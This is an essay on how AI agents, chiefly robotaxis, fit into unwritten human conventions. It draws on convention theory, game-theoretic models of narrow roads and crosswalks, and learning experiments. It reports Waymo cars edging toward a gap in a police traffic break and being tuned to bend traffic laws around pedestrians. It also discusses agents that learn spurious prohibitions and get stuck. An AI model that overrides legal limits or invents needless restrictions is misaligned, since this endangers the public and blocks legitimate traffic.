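# AI agents in institutions built on unwritten human conventions

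## Unwritten conventions and the two ways to fit agents into them

An AI agent is a machine or program that pursues a goal with little step-by-step direction from a person. Self-driving cars are agents, and so are programs that shop on websites or handle tasks inside a company. Many agents now work in places that people built for one another and that run partly on unwritten conventions. An agent that misses a convention can block a street or offend people in an office without breaking any rule. Its makers can try to get it to follow the convention, or someone can change the street or office so that the convention no longer matters.

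### Two cars on a narrow road

Suppose two cars meet on a road too narrow for both. One has to stop or reverse to a wider spot to let the other through. Drivers usually settle this in a few seconds. The one nearer a wider spot pulls in, perhaps with a flash of the headlights, and the other lifts a hand in thanks.

Pulling in when you are nearer the gap is a *convention*, a regularity people follow because they expect others to follow it, where another regularity could have served as well. "Whoever arrived second pulls in" would also work if both drivers followed it. The lifted hand belongs to a *social norm*, a shared expectation about how one ought to act, backed by approval or disapproval. Leaving out the wave doesn't cause a crash, but people mind. A *formal rule* is a written rule with an authority behind it, such as a traffic law or a website's terms of use. For example, California's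 Vehicle Code section 21661 requires that when two vehicles meet on a slope too narrow for passing, the driver going downhill must yield and, if necessary, back up to a place where they can pass.

The same behaviour can fall under more than one of these. Giving way to uphill traffic is law in California. In Britain it is closer to advice, because under rule 155 in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, drivers on single-track roads should give way to traffic coming uphill "whenever you can". It could still persist as a plain convention among drivers who had read neither text.

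Conventions differ from norms mostly in why people follow them. A driver who knows that everyone else keeps right has a selfish reason to do the same. Following a norm often requires a small sacrifice, like waiting when you could have pushed through. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), therefore ties norms to the beliefs that enough other people comply and that enough of them expect you to comply.

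In October 2026, a video from Austin, Texas, showed three robotaxis, a Waymo, an Amazon Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab, stuck face to face on a narrow street with parked cars along both sides. According to the person filming, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried reversing to make room, and several rounds of this did not clear the street (reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁*, 2026). In *First Robotaxi Triell*, the blogger Mario Herger (2026) observed that developers had trained these vehicles to cope with erratic human drivers, but that the vehicles now meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. One clip can't show how often this happens, but it does show that one party's courtesy is not enough if the other doesn't act on it.

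### Lewis's account

The standard philosophical account of convention is David Lewis's, from his 1969 book *Convention*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the definition and the long argument over it. Lewis starts from a group of people who face the same kind of situation again and again, with several ways to coordinate. In plain words, a regularity in their behaviour is a convention if:

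1. everyone follows it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to follow it;
3. they all have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. each prefers that everyone follow it, provided at least all but one do;
5. each would prefer that everyone follow some other, incompatible regularity, provided at least all but one followed that.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fourth clause is why a convention keeps itself going. The fifth makes it arbitrary. Driving on the left, for example, would work as well as driving on the right. Lewis's final version allows occasional exceptions.

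Nothing in the list requires an agreement. David Hume, on whom Lewis built, gave the example of two men in a boat who row in time with each other without promising anything. A *tacit convention* is one that people follow although nobody has written it down, often without being able to state it. The philosopher Tyler Burge went further than Lewis and argued that people need not be aware that their convention is arbitrary. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still conventional, Burge argued, because they could have learned another with similar effort and it would have served them about as well. If Burge is right, an engineer who tries to collect the conventions of a place by asking the people there may miss some of them.

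The narrow road does not fit Lewis's definition comfortably, because each driver would rather the other one reversed. The economist Robert Sugden argued that conventions can govern such conflicts, as when two people want the same object and the one already holding it keeps it. Someone who benefits from that convention would like everybody else to give in, so Lewis's fourth clause fails. The road is a milder case, because if both drivers wait, they are stuck and both lose. The looser definition given earlier covers both Sugden's cases and Lewis's, and coordination theory shows which patterns can last in each.

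The common-knowledge condition also has critics, and it seems weakest when one party is a machine. A driver facing a robotaxi has little idea what its software predicts about her, and the software can base its predictions only on her movements.

Lewis also thought that conventions tend to turn into norms. Once a regularity holds, people know that others expect and want them to keep to it, and anyone who departs from it risks reproach or distrust. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, illustrate the change with people walking on a pavement. They keep right first out of habit, then to avoid bumping into each other, and finally because it seems the proper thing to do, so that someone walking alone in the middle of the night still does it. Margaret Gilbert objected that rational agents could share a convention without treating it as a norm at all. She may be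 right, but in practice an agent that departs from a settled convention is likely to cause resentment as well as delay.

### Why institutions leave so much unwritten

An *institution* is a lasting arrangement of formal rules, norms and conventions that organises some activity, such as traffic, a market or a firm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Francesco Guala describes institutions as rules in equilibrium, meaning that the rules point people towards certain actions and each person has reason to take those actions provided the others do. Much of what guides people in an institution is unwritten.

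Partly this is because written rules don't cover every situation. The California section quoted above applies to slopes and does not settle who backs up on a level street between parked cars. Rule 146 of the Highway Code warns drivers about unmarked junctions on country lanes "where nobody has priority". Software has gaps too. Waymo had put driverless cars into 15 US cities by August 2026, and they kept running into situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

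Rules also conflict with each other or with the purpose of driving. In *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, Herger (2026) describes a driver in San Francisco who came across 23 Waymos held up behind a van in November 2026. The van had apparently parked in the lane, and a double solid line kept the Waymos from going round it. Many human drivers would have checked for oncoming traffic and crossed the line. In Britain, rule 129 lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if necessary and if the road is clear. So drafters can sometimes write the convention into the rule, but only for situations they have thought of.

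And rules can be too slow. On 6 November 2026 the California Highway Patrol had to clear debris from a freeway and used a "traffic break", in which patrol cars slow and hold the traffic behind them. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, and officers closed the gap. The officers had the formal authority they needed, but drivers had to work out for themselves that a row of police cars holding traffic means the road is closed, even if there is a gap.

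People fill these gaps with signals and habits, which sometimes contradict the written rules. Under rules 110 and 111 of the Highway Code, drivers should flash their headlights only to show their presence, and should never take a flash as an invitation to proceed. In practice, drivers routinely flash to let others go first, and others accept. A flash from a car that is slowing down usually means "go ahead", while a flash from one that is speeding up means the opposite. A self-driving car designed from the Highway Code alone would not recognise the offer.

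Websites also combine formal rules with unwritten conventions. In an example from Mellema and colleagues, clicking a web shop's "buy" button formally counts as accepting the terms of sale. Shoppers just know that an asterisk marks a required field and that putting something in the basket doesn't commit them to anything.

In an office, the unwritten part can be even larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on norms describes an employee who expects pay to follow seniority and so doesn't even try asking for a salary that matches her education. Nobody needs to have forbidden the request. An AI assistant that drafted it for her using only her contract and CV could embarrass her even if it got every fact right.

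### Changing the agent or changing the place

*Adaptation* means changing the agent so that it recognizes and follows existing conventions. Programmers can write a convention into the agent as an instruction or train the agent on records of what people do. They can also enable it to work out, during an encounter, how the other party is responding.

The last of these matters a great deal on a narrow road. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) compares two ways of planning a path through a narrowing. In the older method, each automated car predicts that the other will hold its speed whatever happens. Both cars therefore foresee a collision, stop short of it and stay there, even though the solution is obvious to people. In the newer method, each car's plan allows for its own effect on the other car, and the two arrive at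 the same solution. When a car using the newer method met a driver who ignored it, the car noticed early and yielded. However, the layout in that test was unambiguous. Where two solutions are equally good, better prediction alone may not be enough to choose one, but a convention can settle the choice.

Adaptation also takes driving skill. *Scene Modeling of Autonomous Vehicles Avoiding Stationary and Moving Vehicles* (2024) describes software that sorts the road ahead into stretches where two vehicles can pass and stretches where they can't. The car can wait at the end of a passable stretch. If there isn't one nearby, it can make one by moving towards the edge of the road or backing up.

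*Redesign* means changing the rules, infrastructure, interfaces or human behaviour around the agent so that it no longer depends on tacit conventions. It takes several forms:

- **Formal rules.** A council makes the narrow street one-way or puts up a priority sign. A website adds terms for automated visitors.
- **Infrastructure and interfaces.** Engineers build passing places or ban parking. Mellema and colleagues mention a school that puts a barrier round a forbidden parking spot, so that nobody can break the rule. The digital counterpart is a separate channel through which a program places an order without reading a page laid out for human eyes.
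- **Human behaviour.** Drivers learn to treat marked robotaxis differently, or a firm tells its staff to put in writing what they used to leave understood.

The last form is probably the hardest to bring about on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Ryan Muldoon with the point that social norms can't be amended as simply as a legislature amends a law.

A third option is to keep a person involved in hard cases, such as a safety driver, a remote operator, or a colleague who approves an action before the agent carries it out. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids describe a version of all three options for traffic. Human backup helps only if it comes quickly. A woman spent 50 minutes at an intersection behind two Waymos that would not move, and eventually called the police, according to Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*.

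Real systems mix the two approaches. *Cooperative Automated Driving for Bottleneck Scenarios in Mixed Traffic* (2024) deals with a two-way street where something blocks one lane. By law, drivers in the free lane generally go first, but they can give up their turn, and in dense traffic the designers want both sides to flow at the same rate. Their cooperative system is added to a car that can already detect other road users well enough to get through the bottleneck among human drivers. The car still has to cope with people who don't have the equipment.

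### Why traffic comes first

*Mixed traffic* is traffic in which human-driven and self-driving vehicles share the road with pedestrians and cyclists. It is the best-studied case of agents among unwritten conventions because the encounters are short, public, and repeated thousands of times a day in much the same form. Cameras can record them, and when they go wrong there is often a police report or a regulator's file.

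Digital settings differ from roads in at least two ways that limit which lessons carry over. First, a bad guess on the road can kill someone within a second or two, while a mistaken order or email may do harm but can often be reversed. Second, road users usually cannot talk to each other. They rely on position, speed, lights and gestures, and a driverless car has nobody inside to gesture back. An office agent can ask a colleague what people normally do, though it may not know when to ask.

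"Safe" here means a low risk of serious harm to anyone the agent affects, including people who never chose to deal with it. On roads, serious harm is mainly death and injury, and on the web and at work it is mainly loss of money, data or access. A traffic jam is an inconvenience, but it becomes a safety problem when it holds up an ambulance. "Fair" concerns who has to wait, pay or change their habits so that agents and conventions fit together, and whether those people had any say.

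The evidence includes mathematical theory, computer simulations, laboratory games, video from real streets, crash and recall records, and trials of redesigned roads. For the web and the workplace, the evidence is mostly tests of agents, along with some legal disputes and case studies. Questions of fairness also need ethical argument, because crash rates don't show who ought to give way.

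## What coordination theory predicts

In a *coordination game*, each party does best by matching what the others do, and there are several stable outcomes. Each stable outcome is an *equilibrium*, a pattern of behaviour that no one can gain by abandoning alone. H. Peyton Young's *The Economics of Convention* (1996) treats a convention as the equilibrium that everyone expects when more than one is possible. Without a convention, Young remarks, two drivers approaching each other would have to get out and negotiate which side of the road to take.

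We can put numbers into such a game to estimate roughly when an agent should follow the convention it finds and when someone should replace it.

### Two conventions on one street

Suppose the drivers in a town have an old convention for narrow streets, and a new one would work slightly better. When two drivers meet, their payoffs (whatever they care about, such as time saved or damage avoided) depend on which convention each follows.

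| | The other driver follows the old convention | The other driver follows the new convention |
|---|---|---|
| You follow the old convention | a | m |
| You follow the new convention | m | b |

A mismatch pays m, which is lower than a or b. Let q be the share of drivers who use the new convention. If you stay with the old one, you get (1 − q)a + qm on average. If you switch, you get qb + (1 − q)m. Switching is better when q(b − m) is greater than (1 − q)(a − m), which happens once q passes this threshold:

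q\* = (a − m) / ((a − m) + (b − m))

With a = 3, b = 4 and m = 0, the threshold is 3/7, or about 43%. Below that share, anyone who switches alone does worse, even though everybody would gain if they all switched. If a mismatch means a crash, so that m = −10, the threshold rises to 13/27, or about 48%. The worse a mismatch is, the closer the threshold gets to half and the less it matters that the new convention is better.

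A robotaxi company with 5% of the town's cars gets a payoff of 3 in every encounter if its cars follow the old convention. If they all follow the new one, they match only each other, and the average payoff falls to 0.2, or to −9.3 when a mismatch costs 10. So a small fleet does best by following the old convention, even where the new one would be better for everyone.

A company with a larger fleet has more choice about which convention to follow. If human drivers keep to the old convention, the company gains by switching all its cars only if they make up more than 75% of traffic (93% with the larger mismatch penalty). But once the fleet passes 43% of traffic, each human driver also does better by switching, so the company might accept a temporary loss and wait for them to follow.

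Cars that can recognise one another can do better by using the new convention among themselves and the old one with people, which gives the 5% fleet an average payoff of 3.05. This works only if the cars share a convention, which the three robotaxis stuck in Austin apparently did not.

### How conventions change

Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) shows that groups of players can learn to coordinate without the common knowledge that Lewis required. Each player sees an incomplete sample of what others have done, makes the best reply to it, and occasionally makes a mistake. A machine can do all of this as well as a person can.

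The mistakes eventually move a group from one convention to another. Suppose ten drivers face the payoffs 3, 4 and 0. In each round, every driver makes the best reply to what the group did in the last round, but has a 5% chance of using the other convention by mistake. If everyone starts on the old convention, at least five drivers must make this mistake in the same round to push the new convention's share past 43%. This happens about once in 16,000 rounds. Going back takes at least six mistakes in the same round, which happens about once in 360,000 rounds. Over a very long time, the group therefore spends roughly 23 times as long on the new convention as on the old one.

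Young calls a convention *stochastically stable* if it wins out in this way when mistakes are very rare. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) similarly found that continual small deviations drastically reduce the number of equilibria that can last.

The better convention doesn't always win, though. In the example, a mismatch hurts both drivers equally. Suppose instead that the driver using the new convention loses 10 and the one using the old loses nothing, perhaps because the new convention has you pull out first. The threshold rises to 13/17, about 76%, and chance now favours the old convention. Economists call the favoured convention *risk-dominant*, meaning that it is the better choice when you have no idea which of the two the other driver will follow.

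Young (2007) illustrates the same point in *Social Norms* with two kinds of money that people can also wear as jewellery. Suppose the first is worth 6 as money and 1 as jewellery, and the second is worth 2 as money and 4 as jewellery. Everyone would be better off using the first, which is worth 7 in total, while the second is worth 6. But the jewellery value counts twice in the process, because people get it whether or not anyone else makes the same choice, so the process selects the second by 10 to 8. By the same reasoning, a new road signal is more likely to catch on if it helps its user even when nobody else understands it.

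With 100 drivers instead of ten, 43 would have to slip at once, and the chance of that in any round is less than one in 10^28, so the change would take extremely long. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) criticises the theory in general for predicting such slow change, but notes that change can come faster when a group can move through a series of small steps. It also reports a proof that the theory can be made to predict any stable outcome if the modeller picks suitable error rates. *State-dependent Stochastic Stability* adds that people deviate more freely when a mistake does them little harm. If so, drivers will experiment with waves and headlight flashes much more readily than with who goes first. Drift seems a poor explanation for a change across a whole city, but it may explain how habits develop on one street.

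When conventions change, they tend to change suddenly. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) describes long periods with little change, followed by a rapid shift once enough people have switched to a new norm. Foot binding lasted for centuries in China, then almost entirely disappeared within a generation.

A committed minority can bring about such a shift by using the new convention whatever everyone else does. In the example, it has to make up at least 43% of drivers, unless others are readier to switch than the payoffs suggest. In a village or a small profession, one respected person may be enough. However, Young points out that prominent people have a lot to lose if the attempt fails, so they may be the least willing to try. A fleet has an advantage because its software can keep to the new convention through months of losses if the company is prepared to pay for them.

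An authority can move everyone to a new convention at once, so nobody has to be among the first to switch. Sweden's government did this in 1967 when it moved traffic from the left side of the road to the right. But the authority must convince people that others will comply, and removing the reason for an old habit may not end it. In the early 1960s, a change in US law made retiring at 62 worth about as much in expected social security benefits as retiring at 65. According to Young, retirements still spiked at 65 until well into the 1990s.

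The theory also predicts that when two groups with different interests bargain over a convention, chance tends to favour a compromise. In an example from *Social Norms*, a landlord and a tenant can settle on contracts that pay them 5 and 1, 3 and 3, or 1 and 5, and the process selects the contract that pays each of them 3.

According to the 2015 review, the group containing the least-informed members can expect to get less, because a few aggressive demands are enough to lower those members' expectations. The review describes a supporting experiment by Gallo, in which buyers in a well-connected network demanded about 10% more than buyers in a network where most had only one contact.

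A robotaxi company can pool the records of every encounter its cars have had, while a pedestrian remembers only a few of her own. If the bargaining result carries over to streets, conventions there might shift in the company's favour. It's far from certain that it does, since people on a street are not openly bargaining over how to divide something.

### When redesign pays

Switching takes effort, and someone has to pay for the signs. If this lowers a driver's payoff by s per encounter, averaged over all the encounters in which she will use the new convention, her threshold for switching becomes (a − m + s) / ((a − m) + (b − m)). With s = 0.5, the threshold is exactly 50%, whether the payoff from a mismatch is 0 or −10.

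If all drivers switch to the new convention together, each gains b − a − s, which is also 0.5. Redesign is therefore worthwhile here, although no driver would start it alone. It stops being worthwhile when s reaches 1, which is the new convention's full advantage, b − a.

The changeover itself may go badly. Suppose each driver loses 200 in total by switching. If there are no mismatches, the driver recovers that loss after 200 encounters. But if each driver also has 20 mismatches on the way, at −10 instead of the usual 3, the loss grows by 260 and takes 460 encounters to recover. That might take a few weeks on a busy street, or years on a country lane. The risk of mismatches also favours changing over quickly, with plenty of warning.

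The example so far assumes that everyone gains equally from the new convention. Suppose instead that it is worth 4 to self-driving cars but only 3 to people, who were already happy with the old one. With s still at 0.5, redesign produces an overall gain only when self-driving cars make up more than half of the traffic. Even then, each human driver is 0.5 worse off in every encounter unless someone compensates them.

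### Playing chicken at a crosswalk

Pedestrians and drivers often want different outcomes. Theorists model this as a *chicken game*, in which each party prefers that the other yield, and the worst outcome is that neither does. Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) applied the game to crosswalks. In his model, the pedestrian yielded to a human driver, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, but crossed when the car was self-driving.

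Suppose a pedestrian gains g by crossing first and loses L if the car hits her, while waiting is worth 0. If the car yields with probability p, crossing is worth pg − (1 − p)L on average, so she should cross when p is greater than L/(L + g).

With g = 1 and L = 999, she crosses only if p exceeds 0.999. If human drivers would stop for her 998 times out of 1,000, crossing is worth about −1 and she waits. If a car is certain to yield, p is 1 and she crosses however large L is, because a collision can't happen and crossing is worth the full gain of 1.

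The value of p depends partly on local custom. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* says that where pedestrians always wait, crossing is riskier, so waiting makes even more sense. A car that always yields would override these differences.

Millard-Ball expects self-driving cars to be slow in dense city centres as a result. In his own summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he suggests that cyclists would ride in the middle of the lane and people would walk more. The cars might also cut in front of each other, each relying on the other to brake. He wrote that the passenger's trip would resemble one along "a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children", a line quoted in The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016).

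He sketches three ways this could go:

- **Pedestrian supremacy.** People walk where they like in the centre, and cars drop their passengers at the edge.
- **A regulatory response.** Cities put up fences, enforce jaywalking laws, and make pedestrians liable for more accidents.
- **Human drivers.** People go on driving themselves because they get through traffic faster.

The first adjusts the city to how pedestrians would behave. The second redesigns it to speed up traffic, leaving people on foot worse off.

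All this assumes that the car has room to brake and that pedestrians know what kind of car is coming. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self-driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's own caveat that people who can't tell which cars are self-driving may keep waiting. With the numbers above, if a pedestrian can't tell the cars apart and human drivers yield 998 times in 1,000, her overall p passes 0.999 only when half the cars are self-driving. If the robotaxis are easy to spot, she can step out in front of one even if it is the only one in town.

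Waymo's experience gives the theory some support. Its cars used to wait politely at stop signs, but Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, found them bending traffic laws and driving impatiently around pedestrians. In a passage reproduced by Human Progress, Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, explained that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive" and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. The theory would predict this change if always yielding puts a car at a disadvantage. But Ludwick's comments concern busy traffic in general and don't show that pedestrians were taking advantage of the cars.

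The alternative to always yielding is *contingent behaviour*, which depends on what the other party does. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a version called Sequential Chicken. The car and the pedestrian approach each other in small steps, and at each step both choose to go slow or fast. Going slow loses time, but if neither gives way, both incur a heavy penalty. The best strategy is partly random. Each side becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but the car always keeps a small chance of not yielding, because otherwise the pedestrian could push ahead.

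A regulator is very unlikely to approve a car deliberately designed to have some chance of hitting someone. Soni and Fox think the threat could be much milder. The car might rely on coming uncomfortably close to people, which imposes a small penalty without touching them.

In one experiment, 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a real automated vehicle. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, the pedestrians had to take tiny steps, and a person on board could cut the power. Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts. They were more likely to have yielded as they got closer, much as the model predicted.

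In the best fit, avoiding a collision was worth only three seconds of the pedestrian's time. Soni and Fox would have expected something like millions of seconds in real traffic. The participants may have been avoiding an awkward near-contact, or they may have known that the vehicle would not hit them. The person on board had to make an emergency stop three times. The pedestrians explained afterwards that they had been deliberately testing that person and would not have pushed so hard without the safety switch. The crosswalk formula predicts this behaviour when p is 1.

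*Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium* (Kalantari et al., 2023) suggests that the standard theory is too simple. This section uses Nash equilibria throughout, so the finding counts against treating the exact numbers here as forecasts.

The order of moves also matters. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), the pedestrian decides first, and the car then either brakes or keeps going. With simulated self-driving cars, there were more cases where the pedestrian crossed and the car kept going, because these cars tended to slow down near pedestrians anyway. An early, gentle slowdown may therefore avoid some of the full stops that Millard-Ball worries about.

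### Cooperation as a choice among equilibria

Developers often train an agent on a fixed record of human behavior and then test it on similar data. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong way to get an agent that cooperates with people. They define cooperation as *equilibrium selection*, the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. On this view, no agent can achieve cooperation alone by scoring well on a task.

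Standard training, they argue, assumes that an agent's actions affect what happens next, but that its overall strategy doesn't change the rules linking actions to outcomes. Once the agent is in use, though, people notice its strategy and adjust. The harder the agent exploits an old pattern, the more reason people have to abandon it. Driving software trained on today's pedestrians would learn that they usually wait for cars, but that will no longer be true if its car always stops for them.

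Trivedi and colleagues argue against trying to predict the adjustment too, because there are no data on a situation that has never existed, people react to predictions about them, and the possible combinations of reactions are too many to model. This seems right about the details, but Millard-Ball needed only a simple game to foresee a problem with cars that always yield. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that even a perfect prediction wouldn't give a company the right to choose a whole town's conventions, and this objection is harder to answer.

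They also argue that competition will weed out uncooperative systems only where people deal repeatedly with partners they can identify, a condition AI systems often don't meet. Robotaxis may be a partial exception. A pedestrian rarely meets the same car twice, but every car in a marked fleet runs similar software, so the fleet can acquire a reputation.

Trivedi and colleagues present an argument, not a new experiment. How much it matters for a given agent depends on whether people can recognise that agent. An unmarked fleet that makes up 1% of traffic hardly changes what anyone should do, so old records may remain a good guide for years, but a marked fleet can change pedestrians' behaviour almost immediately. Trivedi and colleagues therefore want developers to test agents against people or programs that adapt to them. They also observe that developers can update software in days, while habits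 and laws take weeks to years to change. This is a practical reason to have the agent do most of the adjusting.

### Assumptions behind the numbers

Nobody measured the payoffs in the two-convention game or the 999 in the crosswalk example, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the percentages. A threshold exists whenever matching matters, but whether it is 43% or 60% depends on values that would be hard to obtain for a real street, partly because someone late for work and someone out for a Sunday drive value a minute differently.

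Such differences between people can determine how far a change spreads. Suppose a tenth of drivers would switch even if no one else had, another tenth once 10% had switched, another once 20% had, and so on. The first tenth then sets off a chain that ends with everyone switching. If the second tenth would instead wait until 25% had switched, the change stops at 10%, although drivers' average willingness to switch has hardly moved. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, a threshold model correctly predicted, for 96% of experimental societies, whether they would tip, so this kind of reasoning can work when researchers control the payoffs. Millard-Ball also told The Register that some people would let self-driving cars through and others would insist on their right of way.

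The game gives a town one value of q, but a driver cares about the people she actually meets. A fleet with 5% of a city's traffic might make up half the traffic around a railway station, and it could tip the convention there without changing it in the rest of the city. *Building Stable Conventions* reports that the long-run advantage of risk-dominant conventions holds for any network of contacts if all mistakes are equally likely. Different neighbourhoods can still keep different conventions for a long time before that advantage takes effect.

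An agent that moves between two conventions needs to know both. Young describes a similar problem with railways in *The Economics of Convention*. New South Wales and Victoria used different track gauges until recently, so every train between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical changeover where the gauges met. Software can switch conventions much more easily, provided it can detect where one ends and the other begins.

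## Computer experiments in which agents learn conventions

An agent has to learn some unwritten rules by watching, because nobody can give it a complete list of them. Researchers have built simulated worlds, from traffic grids to card games, to test how well agents do this.

### Practising alone and meeting strangers

In *self-play*, an agent learns a game by playing it many times against copies of itself and repeating whatever earns a reward. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess and Go. In these games one side's gain is the other's loss, so a fully trained strategy holds up against any opponent. In a coordination game, the copies can settle on any of several conventions, so the agent may do badly with a new partner who follows a different one.

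In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained groups of ten simulated drivers on a grid. A driver earned 1 point for reaching its goal, lost 5 for hitting another driver, and could see only its immediate surroundings. Over 20 separate training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. Each group did well on its own, but a driver moved from a left-hand group to a right-hand one scored much worse.

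Their remedy was to give the agent a small sample of what the existing group does. During training, the agent then maximises

reward from self-play + λ × log-likelihood of the observed actions

where λ sets how much the sample counts. Self-play supplies the driving skill, and the sample pushes the agent towards the right side of the road. Twenty observations, two from each driver, were enough. Copying the same 20 observations without self-play did not work, because they cover very few of the situations that a driver meets.

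The method also worked where the convention was harder to guess. In one game, a speaker uses one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 codes. In another, two hunters can each gather plants worth 1 point, or catch a stag worth 5 points to each if they reach it together. A hunter who reaches the stag alone gets nothing. Agents trained by self-play alone never learned to hunt together, but agents that also had a sample of hunters' behaviour often did. An agent can therefore learn a better convention from a community than it would have found alone.

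All this assumes that the community already has a stable convention. That assumption is reasonable for which side of the road to drive on, but less so for a crosswalk where pedestrians are still getting used to robotaxis.

For cases where an agent has nobody to watch beforehand, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed training agents to avoid arbitrary choices. Suppose you and a stranger each pull one of ten levers, and you score only if you pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play picks one of the nine and always matches its own copy. With a stranger who picks one of the nine at random, it matches one time in nine and averages 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one both players can single out.

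*Other-play* trains an agent to find such solutions by randomly relabelling the game for its partner. The agent looks for the strategy with the best average score over all the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. A private code that depends on particular labels then stops working, so the agent learns not to use one.

Hu and colleagues tested how well agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. Agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one case, an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this as "play your second card". Other-play, a training method that shuffled the colours, raised the average with agents from other runs to 15.32. Adding a training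 task in which the agent predicts which cards are playable raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club then averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Other-play has two weaknesses. The programmer has to tell the agent which relabellings leave the game unchanged, which is easy for card colours but hard for a street. The method can also produce several equally good but incompatible strategies, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They proved that a tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but noted that researchers had wanted to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking. The choice between driving on the left and on the right is a tie of this sort. A car can't work out which side a country drives on by reasoning alone, so someone has to tell it or it has to observe traffic.

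### Inferring rules from what others do and avoid

A sample of behaviour can lead an agent to the right convention without giving it a rule it could state. By contrast, Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that infer explicit rules. Each agent assumes that the others share a set of norms and mostly comply with them while pursuing their own interests. It works out what the others would do if they cared only about their own rewards, and treats any unexplained departure from that behaviour as evidence of a norm.

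Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 5% chance that a norm forbids entering other people's apple patches. It then sees someone walk round a patch, which is three times as likely if the norm exists as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds triple from 1:19 to 3:19, so the probability rises to about 14%. After the newcomer has seen six detours, it is about 97%. Once the probability is high enough, the newcomer complies too, because Oldenburg and Tan gave it a built-in penalty for breaking norms it believes exist.

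In one simulated world, agents eat apples that regrow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including a ban on taking apples from other agents' territory and a duty for "cleaners" to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. A newcomer had 68 candidate norms to consider. After 300 steps it had acquired, on average, 83% of the norms the experienced agents followed, whereas earlier methods that learn by trial and error needed millions of steps.

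But only 32% of the norms the newcomer learned were real, so in a typical run it would have learned roughly four real norms and nine spurious ones. Some spurious norms merely overlapped with real ones, such as a duty to clean at 40% pollution. Others came from coincidence. For example, the newcomer concluded that moving about was forbidden when the river was more than 55% polluted. It had never seen anyone move about at that level of pollution, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty.

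A self-driving car could make the same mistake on a real road. If it has rarely seen drivers cross a double solid line, it can't easily tell whether they think crossing is forbidden or have just seldom needed to. More observation doesn't necessarily help, since the share of learned norms that were real fell from 47% to 32% as the simulation went on. A car that learns too many prohibitions is unlikely to hit anyone, but it may well get stuck behind a parked van because it won't cross the line to pass.

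The newcomer also missed a real norm, that "farmers" should pay their cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed. The newcomer gave this norm a probability of only 40%, apparently mistaking a norm that was hard to follow for one that didn't exist.

Oldenburg and Tan then gave the agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer that knew no norms. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. Every agent demonstrated the ban, while a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. The software probably also made duties harder to pass on, because agents reconsidered which norms to follow every ten steps and would abandon a half-finished task. The result suggests that an agent needs more time to learn conventions that apply only to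 a few people, like those of a particular job, though it doesn't show that duties are always harder to pass on.

The simulation had no punishment or approval. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge this gap, but think the motivation to comply matters less for machines because developers can often build it in. They also note that people decide when a norm is worth following and adapt it to new circumstances, while their agents only complied. This is a serious limitation for a self-driving car behind a parked van, because the car has to judge whether the usual rule still makes sense.

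### Rules that seem pointless

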